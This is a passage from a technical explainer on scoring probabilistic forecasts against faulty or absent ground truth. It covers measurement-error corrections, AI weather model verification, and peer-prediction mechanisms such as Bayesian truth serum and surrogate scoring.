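Rare events are also difficult because a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate greatly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the estimate to count similar pairs among 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers. The classifier's measured false-positive rate of 3.2% came from three errors in 94 checked pairs. If the classifier called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.1%. But three errors in 94 are also compatible with a true rate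 of 1%, which would make the corrected share 4.6%, or a true rate of 5%, which would make it zero. The paper's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty.

No formula can correct for a judge that never flags a defect. In that case q = 0, and the estimate can't be above zero for any judge with a positive J. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations from AI agents that handle transactions, in which an automated judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

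### Measuring calibration with noisy labels

The same algebra can estimate a forecaster's calibration error. The usual method sorts forecasts into bins of similar confidence and compares the average report in each bin with the share of "yes" outcomes. Suppose the reports in one bin average 0.9, but only 73% of the recorded outcomes are "yes". The forecaster looks overconfident by 17 points. With the error rates of the running example, the corrected share is (0.73 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.9, so the forecaster is calibrated in this bin. The correction requires knowing how many labels in each bin are wrong, but not which ones.

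Penso tested this on medical images with 20% of the labels changed at random. One network for chest X-rays had a calibration error of 4.6%. Adjusting its confidence to the noisy labels raised the error to 11.8%, while using the corrected shares lowered the error to 1.5%, about the same as with clean labels. Those results used the true noise rate. In a later test with 5% noise, the error was 4.3% with the true matrix, 5.9% with no correction and 12.8% with an estimated matrix. Penso attributes the estimated matrix's failure to unbalanced data, as more than 60% of the X-rays showed no disease. Without the "no finding" images, the estimated matrix did slightly better than no correction.

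Hanada and Futami estimate the error rates from repeated labels instead. On census income data with simulated labellers, adjusting the models to the average label raised their calibration error from 6.6% to 9.2%, and the corrected adjustment lowered it to 0.8%. They also used photographs with labels from three people each, whose mistakes may not have been independent. Adjusting a model to the average label made it look better calibrated against the labellers but worse against the reference labels, and the correction reversed both changes.

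The method assumes that the labellers' error rates don't vary with the model's confidence. This assumption fails if labellers and models struggle with the same cases. The estimate of calibration error is also too high for a well-calibrated model, because chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling, and dividing by J enlarges them. In a simulation with 8,000 cases and three labels for each, a perfectly calibrated model had an estimated calibration error of at least 1.3% on average.

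## How should forecasts of quantities be scored against faulty measurements?

Weather forecasters also predict quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature or wind speed. A thermometer usually reads a little high or a little low, so two error rates are no longer enough, and a scorer needs to know how much its readings differ from the true temperature. The forecast is now a distribution, which gives for every value x the probability F(x) that the outcome will be x or less.

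The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It applies the Brier penalty at every value of x and adds up the results:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster puts all the probability on 18 °C and the temperature turns out to be 21 °C. F is then wrong by 1 at every value between 18 and 21 and right everywhere else, so the CRPS is 3 degrees, which is just the absolute error. A normal (bell-shaped) forecast centred on 18 with a standard deviation of 2 would get 1.99 instead. If the temperature had been exactly 18, it would have got 0.47, the price of admitting uncertainty. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, because at each x the Brier penalty is lowest when F(x) is the true probability.

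### How measurement error widens the best forecast

Suppose the true temperature is normally distributed around 18 °C with a standard deviation of 2, and the thermometer adds an independent normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the readings have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. When forecasts are scored against these readings, the best forecast under any strictly proper rule is therefore a normal distribution centred on 18 °C with that larger standard deviation. If the error has another shape, the best forecast is still the distribution of the true temperature plus the error, which is called the convolution of the two distributions. If the thermometer also reads half a degree high on average, the best forecast moves up by half a degree.

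An honest forecaster looks overconfident against these readings, since a 95% range based on the true spread contains only 92% of them. But the CRPS charges little for honesty here. When forecast and readings are both normal with the same centre, a stated spread of s has an expected CRPS of

(√(2(s² + t²)) − s)/√π

where t is the standard deviation of the readings. That gives 1.265 for an honest spread of 2 and 1.262 for the best spread of 2.24. Instrument error matters more for short-range forecasts, which can be sharper than the instrument. If the true spread is 0.5 and the instrument's error is still 1, honesty costs 0.695 and the best report, a spread of 1.12, costs 0.631.

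### Adding the error to the forecast, or taking it out of the score

One repair, the counterpart of the forward correction for yes-or-no events, is to spread out the stated distribution by the instrument's error before scoring it against the reading. In the example, a stated spread of s becomes √(s² + 1), which matches the readings only if s = 2. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* proves that this correction makes honesty optimal for any proper score and any known error distribution.

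The scores still depend on the instrument. Suppose a weather service improves its forecasts, so that the honest spread falls from 2.2 to 2 degrees, and in the same year replaces perfect thermometers with cheap ones whose error is 1 degree. Its average CRPS against the true temperatures would fall from 1.24 to 1.13. But its average CRPS against the thermometer readings, with the thermometers' error added to the forecasts, rises from 1.24 to 1.26, so the service appears to have got worse.

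Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, set out to solve both problems, the reward for forecasting the reading and the dependence on its quality. Ferro's "error-corrected" scores have the same average, for each possible true value, as the score against that value. They are the counterpart of the backward correction. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log penalty against a reading z becomes

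log σ + ((z − μ)² − ω²)/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π

where ω is the standard deviation of the instrument's error. The error adds ω² on average to the squared distance between the reading and μ, and the formula takes it off again. In the example of the weather service, the average penalty falls from 2.21 to 2.11 whichever thermometers it uses. This is the repair to choose for comparing forecasters whose instruments differ in quality.

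As with yes-or-no events, the correction makes scores noisier. If σ = 0.5 and ω = 1, the corrected score of a single honest forecast has a standard deviation of 3.5, compared with 0.7 when the forecast is scored against the truth. For quantities, Ferro proposed corrected versions of the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which depends only on the forecast's mean and variance and is equivalent to the log penalty when forecasts are normal. The score is proper but not strictly proper, so a forecaster who gets the mean and variance right can misstate the shape of the distribution without worsening the expected score.

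When measurement errors are normally distributed, this kind of correction cannot be exact for the CRPS of an ensemble, the list of simulated outcomes that weather models usually produce. Plotted against the outcome, the CRPS of an ensemble has a kink at each value on the list, but averaging any corrected score over a normal error gives a smooth curve.

Both repairs also require the scorer to know the size of the measurement error. If the scorer assumes the thermometer's error is 1.5 when it is 1, the forecaster expects the best score under either repair by stating a spread of √(5 − 2.25), or about 1.66, which is too narrow.

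It can also be unclear whether an error belongs to the forecast or the measurement. A weather model predicts the average wind over a grid cell many kilometres wide, while a station measures the wind at one spot. A speaker at a verification workshop held by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2007) noted that adding the observation error to a forecast treats it as a fault of the forecast, such as a failure to represent small-scale detail, whereas removing it from the observations treats them as wrong. Someone siting a wind turbine needs to know the wind at that spot, so the forecast should account for local variation and the score should correct only for the anemometer's own error.

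### Averaging over what the truth could have been

Ferro's method starts from a true value and models what the instrument might have shown. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, instead start from the reading. They work out how likely each true value is given that reading, then average the ordinary score over those values, weighted by probability.

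That requires a prior distribution for the true value, such as the long-run climate. Suppose temperatures on this date vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the instrument's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. By Bayes' rule, a reading of 5 degrees above average implies a true value around 4 degrees above average, with a standard deviation of 0.89. The estimate is closer to the average than the reading is because extreme readings are partly the result of large errors.

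For any fixed forecast, this score has the same mean as the score against the truth. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, proved that it varies less than Ferro's. For a forecaster who states the climate distribution in this example, their formula gives Ferro's corrected log penalty 2.4 times the variance of this score, so estimating the average equally well would take about 2.4 times as many readings.

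Bessac and Naveau tested the method by simulation. They drew true values with a standard deviation of 2, added errors with variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and averaged the log penalty over 1,000 readings at a time. Their test rejected a forecast as imperfect if its average was too far from what a perfect forecast would get against the true values. With their score, the test detected faulty forecasts about as well as it did with the true values. With the uncorrected score, it rejected the perfect forecast far too often. This is unsurprising at the highest noise level, where the errors add 0.125 to a perfect forecast's average penalty, more than four times the standard error of an average over 1,000 readings.

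They also scored a model's wind forecasts for a station in Wisconsin in January 2012, using 744 hourly measurements and assuming an instrument error of 0.5 metres per second. The standard deviation of the individual scores is in brackets.

| | Log penalty | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score against the truth | 1.76 | 0.73 |
| Uncorrected score | 1.97 (1.52) | 0.82 (0.67) |
| Bessac and Naveau's score | 1.81 (1.15) | 0.73 (0.48) |

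The agreement is weaker evidence for the correction than it seems. Nobody knows the true wind speeds, so the first row comes from a fitted distribution, and the correction relies on the same distribution.

The method has a more serious weakness when forecasters know more than the climate record. Suppose a forecaster sees a hot spell coming and expects tomorrow to be 5 degrees above average, with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer will move the thermometer reading a fifth of the way back towards the average. The forecaster should therefore expect the values that enter the score to have a mean of 4 degrees above average and a standard deviation of 1.44, and reporting that distribution gives the best expected score. The proof that the means agree holds the forecast fixed while the truth varies as the climate does, but a skilled forecaster's reports vary with the truth. To make honest reporting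 optimal under this method, the scorer would have to know what the forecaster knows. Ferro's correction doesn't have this problem because it is right for each true value separately.

### A correction that counted the error twice

It is easy to make things worse by allowing for measurement error in an intuitive way. Brehmer and Gneiting discuss a version of the CRPS that Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir proposed in 2012. The ordinary CRPS compares the forecast curve F(x) with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation. Since the observation is uncertain, the modified score replaces the step with a gradual rise, Φ(x − z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the instrument's error:

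∫ (F(x) − Φ(x − z))² dx

This modified score is improper. At each x, the forecaster minimizes the expected squared penalty by stating the average of the target. The average of those gradual rises is the distribution of the readings, widened again by the instrument's error. In the running example, the readings have a variance of 5, which already includes the error, and the modified score adds the error a second time. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating a spread of √6, or 2.45, which is further from the true 2 than the 2.24 that the ordinary CRPS rewards.

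To allow for instrument and rounding errors, Pinson and Hagedorn (2012), in *Verification of the ECMWF ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, drew many possible true speeds around each reported one and computed the scores for each draw. This indicates how uncertain the scores are, which was their purpose. But Brehmer and Gneiting show that the CRPS averaged over such draws equals the modified score plus a constant, so it would reward the same excessive spread. Bessac and Naveau avoid this by using the climate to shift the possible values towards the average.

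Brehmer and Gneiting's general repair, "properization", has the scorer make the adjustment that a forecaster would otherwise make to game the score. Let P* be the report with the best expected score for someone who believes P. When a forecaster reports P, the scorer replaces it with P* and applies the original score to that. Someone who believes P can't expect to do better than P*, and can get P* scored by reporting P honestly. For the modified CRPS, P* is P spread out by the instrument's error, so the scorer spreads out every forecast this way before comparing it with the gradual rise.

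This repair only makes forecasters honest about the number that enters the formula. If that number is a noisy thermometer reading, the properized score rewards a spread of 2.24, which is an honest forecast of the reading. To get an honest forecast of the temperature, Brehmer and Gneiting suggest the same method as the first repair, which is to spread out the forecast and then score it using the ordinary CRPS with its sharp step.

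Properization doesn't guarantee that honesty is the only best report. For example, properizing the absolute error for yes-or-no forecasts produces the count of wrong calls. Properization also fails if no best report exists. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this happens with an older score for quantities, which rewards the probability that a forecast puts within a fixed distance of the observation, if forecasters may choose from a wide enough range of distributions.

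### When two records of the weather disagree

Meteorologists often score forecasts against an analysis instead of instrument measurements. An analysis is an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere, made by combining observations with a weather model. It covers places without stations, but it includes the model's errors, which a forecast from a related model may share. Pinson and Hagedorn scored ECMWF's three-day wind forecasts at 633 European stations in the winter of 2008–09. The average CRPS was 1.23 metres per second against the stations' measurements, 0.32 more than against the analysis. At about a tenth of the stations, the forecasts scored better against the measurements.

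AI weather models can learn the biases of an analysis directly, because engineers train them on one. *MAUSAM (2025)* compared several such models over South Asia. All but one had their lowest errors against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather they had trained on. Their errors against 458 Indian weather stations were 15% to 45% higher.

This can decide which forecast looks best. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat over land in 2022. It scored the forecasts against ERA5 and against a newer analysis, HRES-fc0, the starting point of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. ERA5 contained about 623,000 record cases and HRES-fc0 about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. The table compares the AI models' Brier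 penalties for records with the ensemble's, for forecasts three days ahead.

| Source of the recorded temperatures | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0 | 24% lower | 21% lower |
| ERA5 | higher | higher |
| 5,778 weather stations | 10% lower | 7% lower |

Both AI models had trained on HRES-fc0. Most of their deficit when scored against ERA5 came from records that appear only in HRES-fc0, to which they gave much higher probabilities than the ensemble did. These forecasts count as hits against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms against ERA5. In 2020, by contrast, an AI model trained on ERA5 clearly beat the ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last against HRES-fc0.

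According to Wessel and colleagues, the choice of record matters less for ordinary weather than for extremes. Even for extremes, it doesn't always matter. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events (2026)* reports broadly consistent results using either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. But Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in the observational reference*, warn against picking the reference arbitrarily when scoring seasonal forecasts.

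Wessel and colleagues applied Ferro's correction for yes-or-no events to the disputed records, treating the disagreement between the two analyses as random misclassification. The AI models then scored better whichever analysis served as the truth. But the disagreement isn't purely random. HRES-fc0 shows many more extremes in mountains and along coasts, and a model trained on it can learn where those are. Station measurements are better evidence for the AI models' advantage because neither model trained on them directly, although both analyses use them.

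## How can honest reports be rewarded when there is no ground truth?

The corrections so far all start from a record of what happened, even if a faulty one. Many questions have no such record. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a health policy that the government rejected, and people alive today may not live to check a forecast for 2150. In such cases, a report can only be scored against what other people say, using methods known as peer prediction.

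Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such methods and considers proper scoring rules superior whenever the truth is available. Researchers don't need the truth for every question. If they will replicate one of ten studies, picked at random, they can score forecasts for that study alone, and forecasters will still do best to report honestly on all ten. But forecasters must be able to collect their payment whatever the outcome. Someone who is paid for a bankruptcy forecast only if the firm survives does best to report a zero probability of bankruptcy.

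The simplest peer method pays people for giving the same answer. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish turned this into a computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. The game produced many cheap labels, but it rewards players for guessing what others will type. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

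### Turning a report into a forecast

Paying for agreement also discourages people from reporting unusual experiences. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers are satisfied 85% of the time if it is good and 45% if it is bad. A dissatisfied buyer should still expect the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.54, so a buyer paid for agreement will claim to be satisfied.

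Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use this example to introduce a better method. Each rater reports only what they personally observed, called their signal. The organiser calculates the probability that someone with that signal should assign to each signal another rater could report, then applies a proper scoring rule to this forecast.

Suppose half of all restaurants are good. A diner's impression is "high" with probability 0.8 at a good restaurant and 0.3 at a bad one. By Bayes' rule, a diner with a high impression should think that the restaurant is good with probability 0.4/0.55, or 0.727. The chance that another diner also has a high impression is therefore

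0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664

After a low impression, the same calculation gives 0.411. The organiser converts a report of "high" into a forecast of 0.664 and a report of "low" into one of 0.411, then scores the forecast against the report of another diner, called the peer.

If the peer is honest, a diner with a high impression has an expected Brier penalty of 0.223 for saying "high" and 0.287 for saying "low". The difference is (0.664 − 0.411)², the usual increase in expected penalty from a wrong forecast. A diner with a low impression expects a penalty of 0.242 for saying "low" and 0.306 for saying "high". Neither diner needs to calculate anything, as long as they trust the organiser to do it correctly.

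The organiser can also use the payments to reward effort. A diner who skips the meal and always says "high" has an expected penalty of 0.260, compared with an average of 0.232 for one who eats there and reports honestly. If the effort of forming an opinion is worth ten cents to the diner, the organiser has to charge at least about $3.50 per point of penalty to make it worthwhile. (A fixed fee can cover the charge without changing anyone's best report.)

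### Why honesty is only an equilibrium

These calculations assume that the peer is honest. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is then each rater's only best response, so honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a rater who alone deviates does worse. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy here, because it isn't always the best response when others are dishonest.

Suppose everyone always says "high". The forecast is then always 0.664 and the peer always says "high", so each diner's penalty is only (1 − 0.664)² = 0.113, about half what it is when everyone reports honestly. A diner who has a terrible meal and says so would get a penalty of 0.347. Saying "high" regardless of the meal is therefore also an equilibrium. It is called uninformative because the reports don't depend on what anyone observed, so the organiser learns nothing from them. Every diner still prefers it to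 the honest equilibrium.

The organiser and the raters must also agree about the probabilities. Under the Brier penalty, a diner does best to give the report whose assigned forecast, 0.664 for "high" or 0.411 for "low", is closer to their own forecast that the peer will say "high". Anyone whose own forecast is above 0.537 should therefore say "high". Suppose a diner has heard good things about a restaurant and is 90% sure that it is good. After a disappointing meal, this diner still expects the next one to say "high" with probability 0.66, and so does best to report "high" despite the disappointment.

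### Asking for a prediction as well

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities. It asks everyone two questions: "What is your answer?" and "What share of people will give each answer?" The second answer gets an ordinary proper score against the actual shares. The penalty on the first is

log(average predicted share / actual share)

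for the answer the person gave, where the average is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

To see why this favours honesty, suppose a diner has a high impression and assumes that everyone else is honest. The diner expects 66% of people to say "high". But people with low impressions will predict only 41%, so the diner expects the average prediction to be about 58%. The diner therefore expects "high" to be more common than people predict, and "low" to be less common. In a large crowd, the expected penalty on the first answer is −0.08 for "high" and 0.37 for "low". For someone with a low impression, "low" has the smaller expected penalty.

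Here too, the method elicits each rater's signal and guarantees that honest reporting is an equilibrium. The raters must still share a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before they observe anything, but the organiser doesn't need to know it. Lehmann notes that an organiser could check this assumption, because an answer and a prediction together imply a prior, and that public survey data often show very different priors. The original version also needs a large crowd, although later versions work with two or three people.

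Bayesian truth serum doesn't remove the uninformative equilibria. If its two penalties have equal weight, the scores across a crowd always add up to zero, so an honest crowd does no better on average than one in which everyone says "high" and predicts that everyone else will too.

### Subtracting the agreement due to chance

If people answer many similar questions, the organiser can measure how often they would agree by chance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. In their method, a rater gains one point for matching a peer's answer to the same question, and loses one point if the rater's answer to a second question matches the peer's answer to a third. The deduction removes any benefit from choosing a popular answer.

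In the restaurant example, two honest diners' reports match 63% of the time when they rate the same restaurant and 50.5% of the time when they rate different ones, so each diner earns the difference, 0.125, on average. Diners who always say "high" match 100% of the time whether or not they rate the same restaurant, so they earn nothing. The table compares the two methods when everybody follows the same strategy.

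| What everyone does | Average penalty, Miller and colleagues | Average payment, agreement minus chance |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.232 | 0.125 |
| Always say "high" | 0.113 | 0 |
| Always say "low" | 0.169 | 0 |
| Say the opposite of what they observed | 0.237 | 0.125 |

The average payment is twice the covariance between the two raters' answers. As in the estimation of error rates from several labels, the covariance is J₁·J₂·π(1 − π), where π is now the share of good restaurants. Honest diners have J = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Ignoring or randomising an impression can only bring J closer to zero, so no other strategy based on the impressions pays more than honesty. But if both raters reverse their answers, both values of J change sign, so their product and the average payment stay the same. Liu and Chen point out that mechanisms designed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium still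 have at least one other equilibrium that pays as much.

This method also rewards a diner for reporting an unusual experience. A disappointed diner expects the peer to say "low" with probability 0.589, compared with 0.45 for a restaurant picked at random. Saying "low" therefore earns 0.139 on average, and saying "high" loses the same amount.

With more than two possible answers, exact agreement is too strict a test. When one person gives a film five stars, another may often give it four. Correlated agreement, which Victor Shnayder and colleagues proposed in 2016, counts two answers as matching if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict. Truth-telling is still among the highest-paying equilibria. But if four stars and five stars match the same set of answers, a rater loses nothing by replacing every four with a five.

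Yuqing Kong's determinant method gives a stronger guarantee. Two people answer the same questions, which the organiser splits into two halves. For each half, the organiser makes a table of how often each pair of answers occurs, with the first person's answers as rows and the second person's as columns. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants.

With two possible answers, the determinant of a table is the "both high" entry times the "both low" entry, minus the product of the two disagreement entries. On average, it is proportional to the covariance between the two people's answers. Multiplying the determinants of two separate tables gives a payment whose average is proportional to the covariance squared, so the sign no longer matters. An honest person therefore gets the highest possible expected payment even if the peer reports the opposite of what the peer observed. Someone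 who is honest about good meals but calls half of the bad ones "high" gets, on average, half the determinant and a quarter of the payment. Someone who gives the same answer every time gets nothing.

The questions must be similar enough that nobody could tell them apart before looking into them. Each person must also answer at least twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so a ten-point scale requires 20 questions. A person who reverses every answer is still paid as much as one who answers honestly.

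### Building a noisy record from peers' forecasts

These methods collect signals and reward informative agreement. But a forecaster's reports can correlate well with other people's even if the probabilities they state are badly calibrated. Liu and colleagues instead ask for probabilities and use the other forecasters' reports to construct a noisy record of the event. They then score each forecast against that record, using the backward correction for known error rates.

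To build one forecaster's record, the organiser picks a random peer for each question and converts that peer's probability into a random "yes" or "no", so that a report of 0.7 gives "yes" 70% of the time. The resulting "yes" or "no" is the recorded outcome z, and its error rates e0 and e1 are unknown.

As with repeated labels, the organiser finds these rates from how often peers agree. Let π be the share of events that really happen, and let u = 1 − e1 and v = e0 be the chances of a recorded "yes" when the event does and doesn't happen. Take three peers for each question and toss a coin for each of their reports. Across many questions, let m₁ be the share of "yes" results for one peer, m₂ the share of questions on which two peers both get "yes", and m₃ the share on which all three do. If the peers' errors are independent, then

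m₁ = πu + (1 − π)v

m₂ = πu² + (1 − π)v²

m₃ = πu³ + (1 − π)v³

These are three equations in three unknowns, because randomly chosen peers from a large crowd all have the same average error rates. The solution starts with the sum and product of u and v:

u + v = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²)

uv = (m₁m₃ − m₂²)/(m₂ − m₁²)

Suppose one peer gets "yes" on 31% of questions, two peers both get "yes" on 19.9%, and three peers all get "yes" on 15.43%. If the answers had nothing to do with the events, two peers would both get "yes" on only 9.6% of questions. The formulas give u + v = 0.9 and uv = 0.08, so u and v are 0.8 and 0.1. The error rates are e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, and 30% of the events happen.

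But swapping "yes" and "no" throughout would again explain the reports equally well, with u = 0.1, v = 0.8 and 70% of the events happening. Comparing four or more peers doesn't help, because those frequencies follow from the first three, as Liu and colleagues prove.

The organiser therefore needs to know, from an outside source, whether more or less than half of the events happen. Someone collecting forecasts about whether a journal's studies will replicate might know that most of them do. If the organiser gets this wrong, a person who believes an event has probability p does best to report 1 − p. If exactly half of the events happen, knowing this can't separate the two explanations. With three possible outcomes there are six explanations, and the organiser must know which outcome is most common and which is least common.

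With enough questions and forecasters, the expected score equals the proper score against the truth. The scores can therefore rank forecasters by accuracy, which the methods based on signals don't aim to do. Liu and colleagues call honesty a dominant uniform strategy. "Uniform" means that each person applies one rule to all their questions, such as "report what I believe", "always say 0.9" or "report the opposite". The guarantee doesn't cover a person who is honest about sport but always says "yes" about politics. If everyone's strategy is uniform, honesty is a best strategy whatever rules the others use, and the only one if the others' average report carries some information about the event.

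Dishonest peers don't give a forecaster a reason to lie, because the organiser estimates the error rates of what the peers actually report. If they all reverse their forecasts, the estimated J is negative and the correction undoes the reversal. If they all say 0.9 regardless of the question, J is zero and the organiser pays nobody, so honesty doesn't reduce anyone's payment. In practice, the organiser should also pay nothing when the estimated J is very close to zero, because dividing by it could produce enormous scores.

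The guarantee assumes that each forecaster is equally well informed on every question, so that the error rates stay the same. It also assumes that the forecasters' information is independent given the true outcome.

### Markets that resolve themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a mechanism that needs only one question. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their probability of the event. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the truth. The final few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the forecast closer to the last one.

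Write s for the forecast a participant found, r for the one they left and f for the last one. The payment is

f·log(r/s) + (1 − f)·log((1 − r)/(1 − s))

Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.25 if the last forecast is 0.9 and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4. Participants therefore do best by reporting what they expect the last forecast to be on average. If everyone else is honest and believes what they see, an honest participant's expectation is their own probability, because nobody can predict which way later participants will be moved by what they learn.

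A participant may still gain by influencing the last forecast. Starting from 0.5, matching a final forecast of 0.95 earns 0.49, while matching one of 0.6 earns only 0.02, so participants have an incentive to exaggerate and pull later forecasts towards certainty. Hiding earlier forecasts would remove that incentive, but participants would then shade their reports towards the common prior, because the last participant wouldn't know what they knew.

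The organiser can solve this by paying people according to the last forecast only if enough others report in between. Each of those people adds independent information, which reduces the influence of any earlier report on the last forecast. With signals like the diners' impressions, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula guarantees that 32 later participants keep the expected distortion below one percentage point. An organiser who wants to pay about 100 people by their forecasts could then close the market with probability 1/132 after each report, and pay the last 32 a flat fee.

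With a large enough gap, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody improves on it and all the scored payments are zero. This makes the uninformative equilibrium less attractive than under Miller and colleagues' method. But honesty isn't a dominant strategy, since a participant who expects the others to lie should predict their lies.

The assumptions are demanding. Participants must share a common prior, update their beliefs rationally and know that everyone else does too. Each new participant must bring some information, and it must be independent of other participants' information, conditional on the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the guarantees for ordinary prediction markets also rely on this independence.

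### Forecasting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is much simpler. The organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups and computes each group's median forecast. Each forecaster is then paid according to how close their group's median is to another group's.

Forecasters are explicitly asked to predict another group's forecasts, in the hope that their predictions will also be good forecasts of the event. The median of several people's estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual estimates, so a forecaster with no special knowledge of the other group may do best to estimate the truth and assume that the group will get close to it. It is also harder for groups than for pairs to coordinate on a false answer.

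Without further assumptions about what forecasters believe, no theorem shows that honest reports score best under reciprocal scoring. A scientist with unpublished results may think that a treatment has a 90% chance of working, but expect the other group's median to be 40%. The scientist then has a reason to pull their own group's forecast towards 40%. Lehmann classes reciprocal scoring as agreement between groups, and also raises the concern that experts may withhold private information.

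### When everyone makes the same mistake

None of these methods can distinguish the truth from anything else that peers have in common. Forecasters who all rely on a newspaper that is sometimes wrong share a source of error, as do the labellers who learned from the same faulty manual. If the forecasters' errors are otherwise independent, the agreement equations will fit perfectly with what the newspaper said in place of the true outcome.

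If forecasters report "yes" 80% of the time when the newspaper says an event happened and 10% of the time when it says it didn't, the organiser will estimate error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. A forecaster who has seen the newspaper deny an event, but has good evidence that it happened, expects a randomly chosen peer to report "yes" with probability 0.1. This forecaster therefore maximises their expected corrected score by reporting 0. In a self-resolving market, the last forecast will also follow the newspaper, however many of its readers make forecasts in between.

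People may also base their reports on something easier to observe than the truth. For example, students might grade each other's essays and be paid for how often they agree on the same essay minus how often they agree on different ones. Careful readers might agree about as often as the diners and earn 0.125 per essay. If half the essays are longer than average and the students pass only those, they will always agree on the same essay and agree half the time on different ones. They will then earn 0.5, four times as much, without reading the essays. The theorem that honesty pays best still holds, because it only covers strategies that start from a student's impression of the essay's quality.

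Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They call shared clues like these "side information" and state that when people can use them to coordinate their reports, no method can guarantee honest forecasts without access to the truth.

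## Do scores based on peers work in practice?

Researchers have tested whether peer scores identify accurate forecasters and whether they make people report honestly. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. If people already say what they believe, a peer score can rank them well even if it gives them no reason to be honest.

### Picking out accurate forecasters

Liu and colleagues calculated surrogate scores for forecasts that earlier projects had collected. Their 14 datasets came from two long-running forecasting tournaments and a series of studies at MIT, where students and laboratory staff answered questions on subjects such as state capitals and art prices. Each dataset had 50 to 122 yes-or-no questions and between 20 and 3,086 forecasters. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could compare the surrogate scores with scores calculated from those answers.

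Forecasters' surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with their true Brier scores on nine of the 14 datasets, and the count was the same with the log score. Proxy scoring, which used an extremized average in place of the outcome, had a correlation that high on at most six datasets, Kong's determinant method on at most two, and correlated agreement on none. Liu and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair to methods with other aims.

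The surrogate scores penalised weak forecasters too little. When the true Brier penalty rose by 0.1, the surrogate penalty rose by only about 0.08 on average. Shared mistakes among forecasters could explain this, because they lead the organiser to underestimate the noise in the peers' reports.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used the same data to test whether peer scores can improve a crowd's forecast. For each question, they averaged only the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of forecasters, or the top ten if that was more. Across the datasets, the average Brier penalty was between 0.111 and 0.115, depending on which of five peer scores they used, compared with 0.145 when they averaged everyone's forecasts. (These figures are half the published ones, to match the formula (r − y)².) The table shows the results for four of the datasets when the top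 group was selected using surrogate scores.

| Dataset | How often the majority was right | Penalty, everyone's average | Penalty, top group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, G2 | 92% | 0.087 | 0.040 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, H2 | 86% | 0.092 | 0.094 |
| MIT, M1c | 74% | 0.174 | 0.057 |
| MIT, M4a | 62% | 0.237 | 0.261 |

On M4a, the top group's penalty was higher than 0.25, the penalty for answering 0.5 to every question. Peer scores can't identify the best forecasters if too many of the peers are wrong.

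A simpler method is to average the whole crowd's forecasts and push the result away from 0.5. On the Good Judgment data, this worked about as well as choosing a top group. But on the MIT dataset M1a, where the majority was right only 58% of the time, it raised the penalty from 0.226 to 0.341. Choosing forecasters by peer score was more reliable across different kinds of data.

### Forecasting replications that nobody will run

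A programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, used surrogate scores before the outcomes were known. It aimed to rate the credibility of about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences but planned only about 250 replications. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe how their team collected forecasts in rounds, each with a week of individual surveys followed by two weeks of trading in prediction markets. In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, an average of fewer than six trades per claim.

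The markets could pay out only on the claims selected for replication, and the results would take a year. So the team gave monthly prizes for the best surrogate scores in the surveys and reports that participation rose.

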